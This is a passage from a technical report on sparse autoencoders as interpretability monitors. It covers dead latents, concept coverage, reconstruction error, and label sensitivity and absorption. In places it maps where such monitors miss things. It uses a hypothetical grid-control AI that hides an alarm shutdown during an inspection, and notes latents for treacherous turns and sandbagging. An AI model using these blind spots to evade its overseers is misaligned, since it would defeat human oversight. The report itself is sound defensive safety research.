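Training can revive dead latents, but slowly. Latents that TopK excluded revive once the stronger ones weaken. Latents with negative strengths revive only as the offset b, which the SAE subtracts from every activation, moves towards μ. In simulations with γ of 30 or more, b had moved only 50% to 70% of the way after 2 million steps, and 75% to 90% of the latents were still dead. The auxiliary loss doesn't revive latents with negative strengths, because it also passes their strengths through ReLU, which gives them no gradient.

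Setting b to the average activation before training avoids the wait. This reduced the share of latents dead at the start of training from 98% to under 5% on AlphaFold3, and from 83% to near zero on ESM3. On ESM3, it also helped the dictionary capture more known biological concepts. An SAE centred this way with 2,048 latents had good matches for 100 of 187 concepts, while an uncentred one with 8,192 latents matched 73.

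Simon and colleagues trained SAEs without dead latents on every language model they tried, and centring made little difference on GPT-2 and Pythia. Outliers may therefore be a minor problem for language models, although this result doesn't establish that for frontier models. Anthropic started b at the average activation in its 2023 work but not in later releases. Nobody has shown whether the omission contributed to the dead latents in the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries. Calculating γ from a sample of activations takes little compute, though, so a team can check each site before starting a full training run.

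### Scoring by direction instead of length

The length of activations can also cause trouble. Apart from the offsets, a latent's strength before ReLU is the dot product of its encoder weights w and the activation x, which equals ‖w‖ × ‖x‖ × cos(w, x). Longer activations therefore produce larger strengths even when their direction is the same. Most modern transformers rescale the residual stream to a standard length before each layer processes it, so the original length has little effect on the subject model's computation, but it does affect which latents the SAE selects.

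Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, replaced the dot product with a score in which training decides how much length should count:

strength = s × ‖x‖^a × cos(w, x) + c

They fix ‖w‖ at 1 and learn s, a and c during training. With a = 1, the score depends on length just as a dot product does, and with a = 0, it ignores length. In their main experiment, a settled at about 0.26.

A standard SAE with about 16,000 latents on layer 27 of Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, had 77.4% dead latents. Cosine scoring reduced this to 28.2%. Tripling the number of latents in the standard SAE raised the dead share to 89.4%, so about 33,000 extra latents added only about 1,500 live ones.

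These runs appear to have left out the auxiliary loss, which makes the improvement look larger than most teams would see. After 500 million training tokens with that loss and a selection rule called BatchTopK, neither kind of SAE had any dead latents at layer 18. However, the auxiliary loss was not enough to prevent dead latents when Naihin and Stambler selected the top k separately for each token, as OpenAI did. After 50 million tokens, 91.7% of the latents in the standard SAE were dead, compared with 6.1% in the one using cosine scoring.

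A live latent isn't necessarily useful. In the 500-million-token experiment, only 13% of the standard SAE's live latents had a counterpart in the cosine dictionary. The rest fired mostly on the quarter of tokens with the longest activations. When Naihin and Stambler used the single best latent to sort texts in each of eight classification tasks, average accuracy was 67% for the standard SAE and 81% for the cosine SAE. But a language model rated about a fifth of the latents in each dictionary interpretable, so the cosine SAE's advantage came from which concepts it had found rather than how clear each latent was.

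Cosine scoring also needs the right starting value for s. The value that worked on Qwen3-8B left every latent inactive at layer 8 of Mistral-7B, where activations are far shorter. Naihin and Stambler fixed this by matching the starting value to the typical activation length. A team with a new frontier model would have to check such settings again.

### Aligned training and overlapping directions

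Brzozowski and Chung fix the dot product of each latent's encoder row and decoder direction at 1. Ignoring offsets, a latent needs this to have a strength of 2 when the activation is exactly twice its decoder direction. Standard training doesn't constrain the product, and for many latents it ends up near zero. Fixing it at 1 reduced dead latents from about 20% to near zero in SAEs with 4,096 latents, without an auxiliary loss. They tested this on Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B, and leave larger models as an open question.

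Chaudhry and colleagues attribute dead latents to overlap between the directions in a dictionary. When many directions are similar, a slight change in the activation can completely change which small set of latents is best under an L1 penalty, and a one-layer encoder can't reproduce such abrupt changes. Their version adds a penalty on squared strengths and reduces the L1 penalty on latents that are often active. On Llama 3.1 8B, with 131,072 latents and no auxiliary loss, it left 39% to 55% of latents dead, compared with 80% to 88% for TopK. But with roughly 32 active latents per token, it explained only 20% of the variance, compared with 51% for TopK, so an overseer would have more live latents but see less of what each activation contains.

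### What has worked at frontier scale

Only the transposed encoder and the auxiliary loss have a reported dead-latent rate on a model as large as GPT-4. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI also centred the activations but did not measure the effect. Cosine scoring and the method of Chaudhry and colleagues have results only on models with up to 8 billion parameters, and aligned training has results only on models with about 2 billion or fewer.

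Small trials are a poor guide to whether the newer methods will scale. In Anthropic's dictionary with 1 million latents, 2% were dead, and the company could not have predicted from that result that 65% would be dead at 34 million. Testing a remedy properly therefore requires a full-size training run.

### Choosing how many latents are active

Even if every latent is alive, researchers have to decide how many should be active on a token. With an L1 penalty they control this only indirectly, through λ, and the penalty also shrinks the latents' activation strengths. On Pythia 70M, Chaudhry and colleagues measured shrinkage of up to about 25% when roughly 22 latents were active per token. An overseer who saves work by ignoring weakly active latents could miss some that look weak only because of the penalty.

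Gao and colleagues tested for shrinkage by freezing the decoder and the choice of active latents, then searching for the activation strengths that gave the best reconstruction. In ReLU SAEs the best strengths tended to be higher than the originals, while in TopK SAEs they were not consistently higher or lower. Correcting the strengths closed only part of the gap in accuracy between the two designs, so shrinkage isn't the only reason ReLU SAEs do worse.

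TopK avoids shrinkage but makes every token use exactly k latents, whether the token is a comma or a word that combines several ideas. Gao and colleagues call this "likely suboptimal" and would prefer to fix only the average number of latents per token. BatchTopK roughly does this by keeping the strongest latents across a whole batch of tokens. But with the usual dot-product score, tokens whose activation vectors have large norms can get a disproportionate number of those latents.

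The wrong number of active latents can also distort the directions an SAE learns. Suppose an SAE has two latents and its data contains two features, "hotel booking" at (1, 0) and "virus" at (0, 1), which always have strength 1 when present. Of every seven tokens, three contain only "hotel booking", three contain only "virus" and one contains both.

With k = 1, the SAE must reconstruct the mixed token from a single latent. If it uses the "hotel booking" latent, it minimizes error by tilting that latent's direction about 17 degrees towards "virus", to (0.96, 0.29). This reduces the total squared error over the seven tokens from 1 to 0.70. The tilted latent matches neither feature, and the "virus" latent is inactive on the mixed token even though that token contains the "virus" feature.

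With k = 2, the SAE can learn both directions exactly, but it doesn't have to. It could tilt the two latents 17 degrees away from each other and still rebuild every token perfectly. A plain hotel booking would then activate the first latent at 1.15 and the second at 0.35, so an overseer would see the "virus" latent active on every booking. In this example, setting k too low hides a concept, while setting it too high can cause false alarms.

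Experiments on real models give indirect evidence about the best L0. On GPT-2 small, whose activations have 768 dimensions, Gao and colleagues found that raising k made latents harder to explain with simple patterns of tokens. Single latents became better at picking out known concepts as k rose, but got worse again at k = 512. On Qwen3-8B, Naihin and Stambler varied k from 10 to 160 in standard SAEs. The share of latents that a language model judged interpretable fell from 53% to 18%, while accuracy with the single best latent was highest at k = 80. Researchers have no independent count of the features active in a frontier model, so they must choose L0 using measures like these, and the best value depends on the measure.

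## Concepts the dictionary misses

A dictionary with no dead latents and a sensible L0 can still leave concepts off an overseer's list in two ways. The subject model may have a feature with no latent of its own, so the list has no entry for that concept. Or the model may be using a part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct, and that part produces no entries. A missing latent is one cause of poor reconstruction, but good reconstruction does not rule out missing latents, and adding latents does not remove all of the error.

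### The London borough test

Templeton and colleagues tested how completely their dictionaries covered families of related concepts. Nobody has a list of Claude 3 Sonnet's features to check a dictionary against, so they used the model's knowledge as a proxy. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough and tens of streets in many of them, so they looked for a latent for each borough.

"Scaling Monosemanticity" tested whether a dictionary had a latent for a concept by running a short prompt that named it, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and recording which latents were active on the last token. Claude 3 Sonnet described what each of the five most active latents responded to. A person then judged whether any description singled out the concept as the main thing the latent responded to. The standard was fairly strict. A latent described as responding to mid-20th-century physicists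 "such as" Feynman failed, while one described as responding to mid-20th-century physicists, "especially" Feynman, just passed.

Even in the dictionary with 34 million latents, only about 60% of London's 32 boroughs passed, so the test found no latent for roughly 13 of them.

Some of those 13 may have had a latent that ranked sixth, or one whose description was too vague to pass. More fundamentally, knowing about a borough may not require a separate feature for it. Templeton and colleagues point out that a model can combine general features to represent something specific. For example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" are together enough to identify New York City. If Claude represents Bexley by combining features for "suburban borough" and "south-east London", the dictionary may not be missing anything. The 60% is therefore a good measure of how many boroughs get their own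 entry, but only indirect evidence of how many features the dictionary lacks.

### How rare a concept can be

Templeton and colleagues also tested 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They chose concepts named by a single word with few other meanings, and counted how often each word occurred in text similar to the SAEs' training data. Elements that occurred often almost always had a latent, but those that occurred rarely or not at all did not.

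In all three dictionaries, a concept became more likely than not to have a latent at a frequency slightly below this:

frequency = 1 ÷ number of live latents

The largest dictionary had about 12 million live latents, so the threshold was a little less than once in 12 million tokens. For the smallest, it was a little less than once in a million. After Templeton and colleagues adjusted for the number of live latents, the results for all three dictionaries fell on roughly the same S-shaped curve, so dead latents directly reduce coverage. If all 34 million latents had been live, the same rule would have put the threshold at about once in 34 million tokens.

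Templeton and colleagues tentatively suggest that the rule is connected to Zipf's law, under which the nth most common item in a population occurs about 1/n as often as the most common one. The millionth most common concept would then be ten times rarer than the hundred-thousandth, so a dictionary that learned concepts in order of frequency would have to be ten times larger to reach concepts ten times rarer.

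That leaves many concepts out of reach. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah notes that the largest dictionary had latents for some San Francisco neighbourhoods, while Claude also knows about small coffee shops and street intersections in the city. He assumes there are at least a hundred such places per neighbourhood, which suggests at least a hundred times as many features, each correspondingly rarer. Like the borough test, this assumes that the model has a feature for each thing it knows. Olah thinks these rare features, which he calls the "dark matter" of interpretability, may be the vast majority, and that without a breakthrough researchers may never be able to find those below some frequency.

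### What a billion latents would cost

Suppose an overseer wants a latent for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. The frequency rule implies that the dictionary needs about a billion live latents to have an even chance of including it. Estimating the SAE's training compute with the formula 12ndT also requires a value for T, the number of training tokens.

The hypothetical case used earlier has a subject model of width 8,192 and an SAE with 16.8 million latents trained on 40 billion tokens. A billion latents is about 60 times as many. If the number of tokens grows with the number of latents n as n^0.65, as Gao and colleagues measured on GPT-4, the larger SAE needs 570 billion tokens. Templeton and colleagues consider a different assumption, that an SAE needs a fixed number of examples of each concept to learn it. The number of tokens then grows in proportion to n and reaches 2.4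 trillion.

| One site, one billion latents | Tokens grow as n^0.65 | Tokens grow in proportion to n |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 570 billion | 2.4 trillion |
| Appearances of the concept in training | about 570 | about 2,400 |
| Training compute | 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| GPU rental at $2.50 an hour | about $100 million | about $400 million |

Training an autoencoder at one site would therefore take about 3 to 12 times the compute that Epoch AI estimates for training GPT-4. The weights, gradients and running averages would fill the memory of more than 3,000 80-gigabyte GPUs.

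These figures hold only if every latent stays alive and the frequency rule still applies to a dictionary about 80 times larger than any that Templeton and colleagues tested. They are also based on 40 billion tokens, which is probably too few for 16.8 million latents, so the compute needed could be higher. Sparse kernels could reduce it by up to a factor of six.

The rule comes from concrete nouns that are easy to count. There are many ways to express an idea such as pretending to be less capable than one is, so searching for one word can't measure how often the idea occurs. Such ideas may be easier or harder for the dictionary to cover than equally rare concrete nouns.

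### Activity that no latent rebuilds

Anthropic's dictionaries left up to 35% of the variance in Claude 3 Sonnet's activations unexplained. To find out whether the unexplained part matters, researchers replace the activations with the SAE's reconstructions while the model is running, then measure how much worse it becomes at predicting text.

Gao and colleagues did this with their 16-million-latent SAE for GPT-4. With the reconstruction in place, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute. Yet the same SAE got 98.2% on a common measure of fidelity:

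fidelity = 1 − (loss with reconstruction − normal loss) ÷ (loss with zeros − normal loss)

The loss here is the model's prediction error on text, and "with zeros" means that researchers replace the whole activation with zeros. Doing this to the residual stream erases everything the model has computed up to that point, so the loss becomes very high and almost any reconstruction looks good in comparison. In an invented example, the normal loss is 2.00, the loss with zeros is 12.00 and the loss with the reconstruction is 2.18. The fidelity is then 1 − 0.18 ÷ 10, or 98.2%. But a language model's loss falls slowly as training compute grows, so an increase of 0.18 can be as large as the gap between one model and another trained with ten times as much compute.

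By Epoch AI's estimate, 10% of GPT-4's compute is about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly six times what was used to train GPT-3. The comparison between GPT-4 running with the SAE and a model trained with 10% of its compute is based on average prediction error, so it doesn't show which abilities suffered. But it raises the possibility that the SAE loses much of what distinguishes GPT-4 from weaker models. That would be a serious problem for detecting hidden cognition, because overseers worry most about what the stronger models can do.

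### Linear and nonlinear error

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2025), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for structure in the reconstruction error. (They use "dark matter" for everything an SAE fails to reconstruct, which is broader than Olah's rare features.) They studied SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and found the matrix B that best predicted each SAE's error from the original activation:

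x − x̂ = Bx + r

Bx is the linear error, and the remainder r is the nonlinear error. A feature without a latent should mostly contribute to the linear error. Suppose an activation x contains 0.5 units of a feature in direction u, and the dictionary has no latent near u. The SAE then leaves out 0.5u, which a linear map can approximately recover from x's component along u. The nonlinear error therefore needs another explanation.

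Depending on the SAE, the linear map predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error. For SAEs with about 60 active latents per token at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues fitted the unexplained share of the variance with this formula:

unexplained share = 0.186 + 2.708 × n^−0.317

The nonlinear error stayed at about 0.122 however many latents the SAE had. Together, these fits divide the unexplained variance into three parts:

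| Latents | Shrinks as latents are added | Linear, does not shrink | Nonlinear, does not shrink | Total unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 12.5% | 6.4% | 12.2% | 31.1% |
| 1,048,576 | 3.3% | 6.4% | 12.2% | 21.9% |
| No limit | 0% | 6.4% | 12.2% | 18.6% |

Engels and colleagues attribute the shrinking part to features that larger dictionaries learn and smaller ones lack. The last row is an extrapolation, since the largest SAE they studied had about a million latents. Outside the middle layers, the nonlinear error was less stable and seemed to fall somewhat as dictionaries grew.

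The evidence suggests that the subject model uses the nonlinear error, so an overseer can't dismiss it as noise. When Engels and colleagues added only this error back to the reconstruction, the model's predictions improved about as much as expected from the error's size. They also tried a slower, more thorough method of choosing which latents are active on each token. This reduced the total unexplained variance by 3% to 5% but hardly changed the nonlinear error, so the SAE's simple encoder is probably not the main cause of that error.

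The evidence that nonlinear error differs in kind from linear error is weaker. An SAE trained on the nonlinear error left 59% of its variance unexplained, compared with 54% for one trained on the linear error. The nonlinear-error SAE's latents were also about five percentage points less interpretable. Both results fit the idea that the nonlinear error contains fewer undiscovered features, but the differences are small.

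These averages don't show whether a dictionary covers rare concepts. Suppose a feature is active on one token in a billion and makes up a fifth of the activation there. Missing it adds only 0.00000002% to the average unexplained variance. An SAE could therefore miss an enormous number of rare features within the 3.3% in the table and still get a good reconstruction score.

An overseer can calculate the error on any single token, though, and could treat an unusually large one as a warning that the list is incomplete. But large errors are common in ordinary text. Engels and colleagues found that larger SAEs mostly have high error on the same tokens as smaller ones, so many of these warnings would only identify text that SAEs generally reconstruct badly.

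### Features spread over several layers

An SAE can also miss a feature because the subject model has only partly computed it at the site where the SAE is trained. Templeton and colleagues believe that many features in large models are in cross-layer superposition, meaning that several layers each contribute part of the feature. Training rewards a model for its predictions, and the reward is often about the same whether the model computes a feature in one layer or spreads the work over several.

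The residual stream reduces this problem because it adds up the outputs of all the layers so far, but an SAE trained there still misses what later layers add. Suppose that in an 80-layer model, layers 10, 30 and 60 add 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4 units to the same feature. An SAE at layer 40 would measure a strength of 0.8, while the final strength is 1.2. With TopK, 0.8 may not be enough to put the latent among the k strongest, and the concept would then be missing from the list even though the model later represents it strongly.

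A second SAE at a later layer would catch this particular feature, but covering another site would take more compute. Crosscoders address the problem more directly, but the ones for Gemma 3 cover only four depths.

### Features that curve

SAEs give each latent one direction, which suits features that are single directions. Olah argues that researchers have often conflated the claim that features combine by addition and become stronger by scaling with the claim that every feature is one-dimensional. He considers the first claim much more important, and a feature can satisfy it while occupying a curve of directions. Templeton and colleagues call such features quite plausible, and Engels and colleagues cite earlier work that found circular representations in Mistral and Llama models.

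Suppose, for example, that a model arranges the days of the week around a circle, about 51 degrees apart, and represents midnight on Tuesday as a point halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday. If an SAE has one latent per day and only one can be active at a time, its reconstruction is about 26 degrees off at midnight and loses 19% of the activation's squared length. With 70 latents around the circle, the largest loss falls to 0.2%, but the dictionary uses 70 latents for one feature. If two latents can be active at once, seven are enough for a perfect reconstruction, but the overseer would see entries for both "Tuesday" and "Wednesday" when the model represents a single moment.

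Curved features could account for some of the nonlinear error. If activations are spread evenly around the circle in this example, and the SAE uses one of seven latents at a time, the best linear map predicts only about 6% of the error. But adding latents would reduce this error, so curves this simple can't fully explain a nonlinear error that stays constant.

Olah points out that neighbouring points on a curve have nearly the same direction, so a real model may bend the curve into additional dimensions to tell them apart. A researcher could mistake those dimensions for noise, even though the model uses them to distinguish similar concepts.

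### Whether a rare plan would still show up

Dictionaries may be worst at covering the concepts an overseer most wants to see. A hidden plan is usually specific, and specific things are rare in training text. Suppose the AI in Colognese's example, which runs a city's energy grid, plans to silence an overload alarm during an inspection so that nobody notices it has cut the supply. Hardly any text describes this plan, so no dictionary of a realistic size would have a latent for it.

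But the plan consists of common concepts, such as "alarm", "switching off", "inspection" and "concealment", whose latents could all be active at once. If three concepts each occur independently once in 10,000 tokens, all three occur together once in a trillion tokens. A modestly sized dictionary can therefore represent situations far too rare to have their own latents.

General warning signs also seem to be common enough for existing dictionaries to capture. Templeton and colleagues found a latent for secrecy in their smallest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet. In their largest, they found latents for treacherous turns, hiding one's strength and developing biological weapons. They did not find this surprising, since the model's training text is likely to include many stories of betrayal.

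A combination of latents does not record how the concepts relate to each other. "Alarm", "switching off" and "inspection" would also be active if an engineer had asked the AI to disable the alarm for routine maintenance. In the energy-grid task, only "concealment" is out of place, so the case for investigating depends on one latent, which might be missing from the dictionary or too weak to make the top k. During a holiday booking, all four would look strange, so an overseer could miss one or two and still notice a problem.

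Missing latents hinder the detection of hidden cognition most when the hidden task resembles the visible one. They are also a bigger problem when the model has learned a concept that rarely appears in the SAE's training data, which often lacks chatbot conversations and AI agent transcripts. A combination of familiar concepts might not describe such a concept at all.

### Dictionaries for one domain

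One alternative to using a huge dictionary to capture rare concepts is to train a smaller one on text where those concepts are more common. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby of the company Parsed tried this with medicine in *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025). They trained SAEs on layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers, and compared them with Gemma Scope SAEs, which were trained on at least 80 times as many tokens of general text.

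The medical SAEs explained about 15% to 20% more of the variance. O'Neill and colleagues' selected examples include latents for infectious mononucleosis, the hair cells of the inner ear and fractures of the femur. Their Gemma Scope examples include latents for the word "often", forms of the verb "get" and the articles "a" and "an". The medical SAEs also left less linear error, as one would expect if they had learned features that the general SAEs lacked. A smaller, mostly nonlinear error remained despite the specialisation.

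Part of the improvement may come from the format of the text. O'Neill and colleagues put all their training examples into the same layout, and an SAE trained on that layout would do better on similar text even if it captured no more medical concepts.

Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, tested more directly whether specialised training improves coverage of rare concepts. They started with a general SAE with 16,384 latents for the original Gemma 2B. They used 9,200 tokens of physics papers to search a general collection of web text for similar passages, then trained the SAE further on the 13.9 million tokens they found. For comparison, they separately trained the same starting SAE further on the whole collection.

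Muhamed and colleagues counted a token as covered if it was among the ten next tokens that at least one latent promoted most strongly. The specialised SAE covered a much larger share of the rare tokens in physics papers, many of which were physics terms. This is only a rough measure, because a latent that makes the word "boson" more likely does not necessarily represent bosons. They found a similar pattern with toxic text.

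Templeton and colleagues couldn't tell whether a concept's frequency mattered in the training data for Anthropic's SAEs, in Claude's own, or in both, because the two datasets were so similar. Muhamed and colleagues changed only the SAE's data, and coverage of rare tokens still improved. An overseer can therefore gain some coverage by choosing the SAE's training text.

The savings could be very large. Suppose a concept appears once in a billion tokens of general text, but only in a domain that makes up a thousandth of that text, so that it appears once in a million tokens within the domain. If the frequency rule also holds there, a dictionary with a million live latents would have an even chance of including one for the concept. With the same assumptions about tokens as before, training it would take 2 × 10²⁰ to 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or roughly $400 to $1,100 of GPU time. Finding the 2 to 6 billion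 tokens of domain text this requires would be harder.

Muhamed and colleagues also changed the loss to give more weight to tokens that the SAE reconstructs badly. If ℓ is the ordinary loss on one token, their version is:

loss = (1 ÷ t) × log(average of e^(tℓ))

For two tokens with losses of 1 and 3, the ordinary average is 2. The new loss is about 2.4 with t = 1 and 2.9 with t = 10, so a high t makes training concentrate on the token with the highest loss. Muhamed and colleagues report that this improved the detection of rare concepts but made control over individual concepts less precise. For an overseer who only wants a warning, the gain may outweigh the loss of precision.

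A domain dictionary requires the overseer to decide in advance roughly where to look, which SAEs were supposed to make unnecessary. But a domain is still much broader than the single property a probe detects, and an overseer could train separate dictionaries for biology, hacking and other known risks, using papers and code as seed text. Choosing seed text for an AI's own plans to deceive its overseers is harder. Most writing on that subject is fiction or speculation, and a model reading about deception may activate different features from one that is deceiving someone.

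## Whether a latent means what its label says

The judge in anomalous concept detection sees only the labels, so it isn't enough for a dictionary to cover the right concepts. Each label also has to be accurate, and its latent has to be active when the subject model uses the concept. Nobody can check this by hand for millions of latents, so researchers have language models grade the labels as well as write them.

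### Writing and grading labels

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues built an open-source pipeline for labeling latents (*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, 2024). They ran the models being studied over 10 million tokens of text and recorded where each latent was active. For each latent, they gave Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model, 40 passages of 32 tokens and asked it for a short label. The passages had the activating tokens highlighted and their activation strengths listed. One latent was active in phrases such as "will return to", "forced to retreat" and "quickly circle back". Its label describes prepositions and verbs of movement or change, often a return or reversal.

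The label depends on which passages the language model is given. If it is given only the passages that activate the latent most strongly, the label tends to be concise but may not fit weaker activations. If the passages are drawn evenly from all activation levels, the label can be too broad to mean much. Paulo and colleagues also expect 32-token passages to be too short for labeling latents that respond to longer stretches of text. A latent that tracks a plan over a whole conversation could be one of these.

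Rare latents may not have enough examples to label them from. In a dictionary of about 131,000 latents for Gemma 2 9B, 30% were active no more than 200 times in the 10 million tokens, and 15% were never active. With text closer to the SAE's own training data, those shares fell to 15% and 1%. An overseer who wants labels for rare concepts therefore has to find text that contains those concepts.

Paulo and colleagues estimate that writing labels this way costs $200 per million latents. The hypothetical case from earlier has 80 sites with 16.8 million latents each, or about 1.3 billion in total. Labelling them all would cost about $270,000, roughly 3% of the $9 million for training.

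More careful labels cost much more. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes an AI agent that writes a label, invents passages to test it, checks whether the latent is active on them and revises the label, over four rounds. With the small model GPT-4o mini, this cost about $6 per thousand latents, 34 times as much as a single attempt. The projected cost with frontier models is just under $125 per thousand. Labeling the 80 dictionaries this way would cost about $8 million with the small model and up to $170 million with a frontier one.

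An overseer could save money by writing cheap labels for every latent and careful ones only for latents that raise an alarm. This would catch labels that wrongly sound alarming, but no one would recheck a latent whose cheap label sounded harmless, even if the label was wrong.

Researchers grade a label by giving it to a language model and asking for predictions. In a detection test, this grader predicts which passages activate the latent. In a fuzzing test, the passages have some tokens marked, and the grader predicts whether the latent activates on those tokens. A label that names the right words but ignores their context can do well on fuzzing but worse on detection, so Paulo and colleagues recommend using both.

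A low grade can mean a poor label or a poor latent. *FADE* (2025), an evaluation method that tries to separate the two, traces some bad results to concepts that were missing from the text. For example, preprocessing had removed line breaks, so the language model had no suitable examples for describing a line-break latent. *FADE* also reports that more capable language models write better labels, so part of this problem should shrink as models improve.

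### Specificity and sensitivity

A label can also get a high grade even if it is too broad. Gao and colleagues describe a case from earlier work at OpenAI in which a unit was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". A label that covered every use of "stop" still got a high grade.

Suppose a latent like this is active on 5% of all uses of "stop", and a test contains 50 passages that activate it and 50 random ones. All 50 activating passages contain "stop", and hardly any of the random ones do. A grader that trusts the label gets almost everything right, although the latent ignores 95% of the uses. Two separate measures make the problem visible:

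specificity = tokens with the latent active and the concept present ÷ tokens with the latent active

sensitivity = tokens with the latent active and the concept present ÷ tokens with the concept present

(Statisticians usually call this kind of specificity "precision".) For the concept "stop", the latent has a specificity of 100% and a sensitivity of 5%.

Specificity is fairly easy to measure, because researchers can check whether the concept is present on the tokens where a latent is active. To measure sensitivity, they also need examples of the concept where the latent is inactive, and they have to find those without relying on the latent's activations. If a concept occurs once in a million tokens, a random sample of 10 million contains only about ten examples.

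Sensitivity matters more for detection, though, because nothing prompts an overseer to investigate when a concept is present but its latent is inactive. An overseer can at least investigate a false alarm, where the latent is active without its concept.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured sensitivity without relying on labels. They gave GPT-4.1 mini 15 passages that activated a latent and asked for ten new passages of the same kind. The latent's sensitivity score is the share of new passages that activate it. They tested latents from a Gemma Scope dictionary of about a million latents for Gemma 2 2B, and most scored well. But of 1,347 latents with an interpretability grade of at least 0.9, 82 were active on at most half of the new passages, including 23 that were active on at most a fifth.

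When generated passages failed to activate a latent, the passages themselves don't seem to have been the problem. People compared them with passages that had activated the latent and rated 79% of them indistinguishable, versus 83% for real activating passages.

Only about 6% of the well-graded latents had low sensitivity, but the sample favoured easy cases. Tian and colleagues excluded 79% of the latents they had drawn, because these either had too few examples in 2 million tokens or often failed to activate on shortened versions of their own examples. They also found that average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew, so the large dictionaries needed to cover rare concepts may detect each concept less reliably.

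The harm from these misses depends on whether they are random. If a latent misses half of the relevant tokens at random, and a model uses the concept on ten tokens, the latent has a 99.9% chance of activating at least once. If the misses follow a pattern, the latent could stay inactive for an entire task.

### Splitting and absorption

One reason a latent's misses follow a pattern is that several latents can each cover part of the same concept, which researchers call splitting. Templeton and colleagues found one latent for San Francisco in their smallest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, two in the middle one, and eleven in the largest, each for a narrower aspect of the city.

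Splitting can be useful. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, gives the example of a latent for "bank" that splits into one for investment banks and one for river banks. But the general concept can also disappear. In an example from *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Martin-Linares and Ling, 2026), a latent for punctuation splits into latents for commas, full stops and question marks, leaving none for punctuation as a whole. An overseer who watches one chosen latent for "deception" would have to find all the latents that replace it in a larger dictionary. Splitting is less of a problem in anomalous concept detection, because the judge reads every active label.

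Absorption is harder to notice. A general latent stays in the dictionary with the same label, but does not activate where a more specific latent does. The survey describes a latent for words starting with S that does not activate on "short", because a separate latent for "short" includes part of the direction for starting with S. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) describes how such a latent might activate on 95% of words starting with S and miss an arbitrary 5%.

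The training objective encourages this. Suppose "deception" and "phishing" are features at right angles, phishing always involves deception, and both features have strength 1 in a passage about phishing. With one latent for each feature, reconstructing the activation takes both latents, at a total strength of 2. If the "phishing" latent instead points halfway between the two features, it can reconstruct the activation alone at a strength of 1.41. Both dictionaries reconstruct the activation perfectly, but the second is sparser, and its "deception" latent does not activate on phishing.

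In this example, the judge would still see "phishing" and could draw the right conclusion. The problem is worse if the specific latent has an innocent label. If sales pitches in the training text nearly always exaggerate, a latent labelled "sales pitch" could absorb "exaggeration", and the labels would not show the judge that the model was exaggerating.

David Chanin and co-authors, who introduced the concept of absorption, look for it with probes. According to Barez and colleagues, absorption appears when a probe for the concept responds strongly to an input and the general latent does not, while another active latent points partly in the probe's direction. This method works for first letters because anyone can list words that start with S. To use it for deception, researchers would first need the labelled examples that SAEs were meant to make unnecessary.

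### Merged concepts and different seeds

Sparsity also rewards an SAE for merging concepts that often occur together. Martin-Linares and Ling give the example of a single latent for "red triangle" instead of separate latents for "red" and "triangle". The "travel vaccination" latent in the three-latent dictionary above has the same problem. If most discussions of hacking in an SAE's training text concern authorised security tests, one latent could represent both hacking and authorisation, and its label might make a real attack look legitimate.

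Patrick Leask and co-authors looked for merged concepts by training a second SAE on the latent directions of the first. They could often approximate a single latent as a sparse mixture of more basic directions. So a latent may not be the smallest meaningful unit, even if its label is clear.

Training the same SAE twice can also produce different latents, because each run starts from random weights set by a number called the seed. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose found that changing only the seed can substantially change which latents the SAE learns. Barez and colleagues report that often fewer than half of the latents stay the same. Latents for common, clear concepts tend to reappear, while those for rare or context-specific concepts vary.

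For an overseer, this means a rare warning sign might have a latent in one dictionary but not in another. Training several SAEs from different seeds and combining their latents would make it more likely that the sign is captured, but each extra seed requires another full training run. Martin-Linares and Ling tried to make the dictionary itself more stable. They repeatedly retrained an SAE with about 65,000 latents, each time keeping the encoder weights of the latents that mattered most for the subject model's predictions. After seven rounds, they had a core of 197 latents. Their selection favours latents that matter on many tokens, so it probably does little for rare concepts.

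### Why a lower loss doesn't settle the question

Absorption and merging can both lower the loss, so a lower loss does not mean better latents. Nobody has a list of the subject model's real features to compare the latents with.

In classical dictionary learning, an algorithm can provably recover the true directions if they overlap little enough. But Barez and colleagues think heavy overlap is probably unavoidable in large language models. In that case, several dictionaries may explain the same activations equally well, and we can't tell from the loss which one the model uses.

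Researchers therefore test SAEs on tasks whose answers they know. Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 160M and compared them on four kinds of ability:

| Ability | Example of a test |
|---|---|
| Reconstruction | How well the subject model predicts text when the reconstruction replaces its activations |
| Interpretability | How well a language model can use a latent's label to predict where the latent is active |
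| Concept detection | How accurately the single best latent sorts texts by topic or sentiment (sparse probing) |
| Disentanglement | Whether editing latents can make the model place Paris in Japan while it still answers that Parisians speak French |

The most striking result came from Matryoshka SAEs, which are named after Russian nesting dolls. Their latents come in groups, and training adds up several reconstruction errors:

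loss = ‖x − x̂₁‖² + ‖x − x̂₂‖² + … + ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²

Here x̂₁ uses only the first group of latents, x̂₂ uses the first two groups, and x̂ₘ uses all of them. The first group has to reconstruct activations alone, so it tends to learn general concepts. This discourages absorption, because if "deception" is in the first group and "phishing" is in a later one, a "deception" latent that did not fire on phishing would increase the error of x̂₁.

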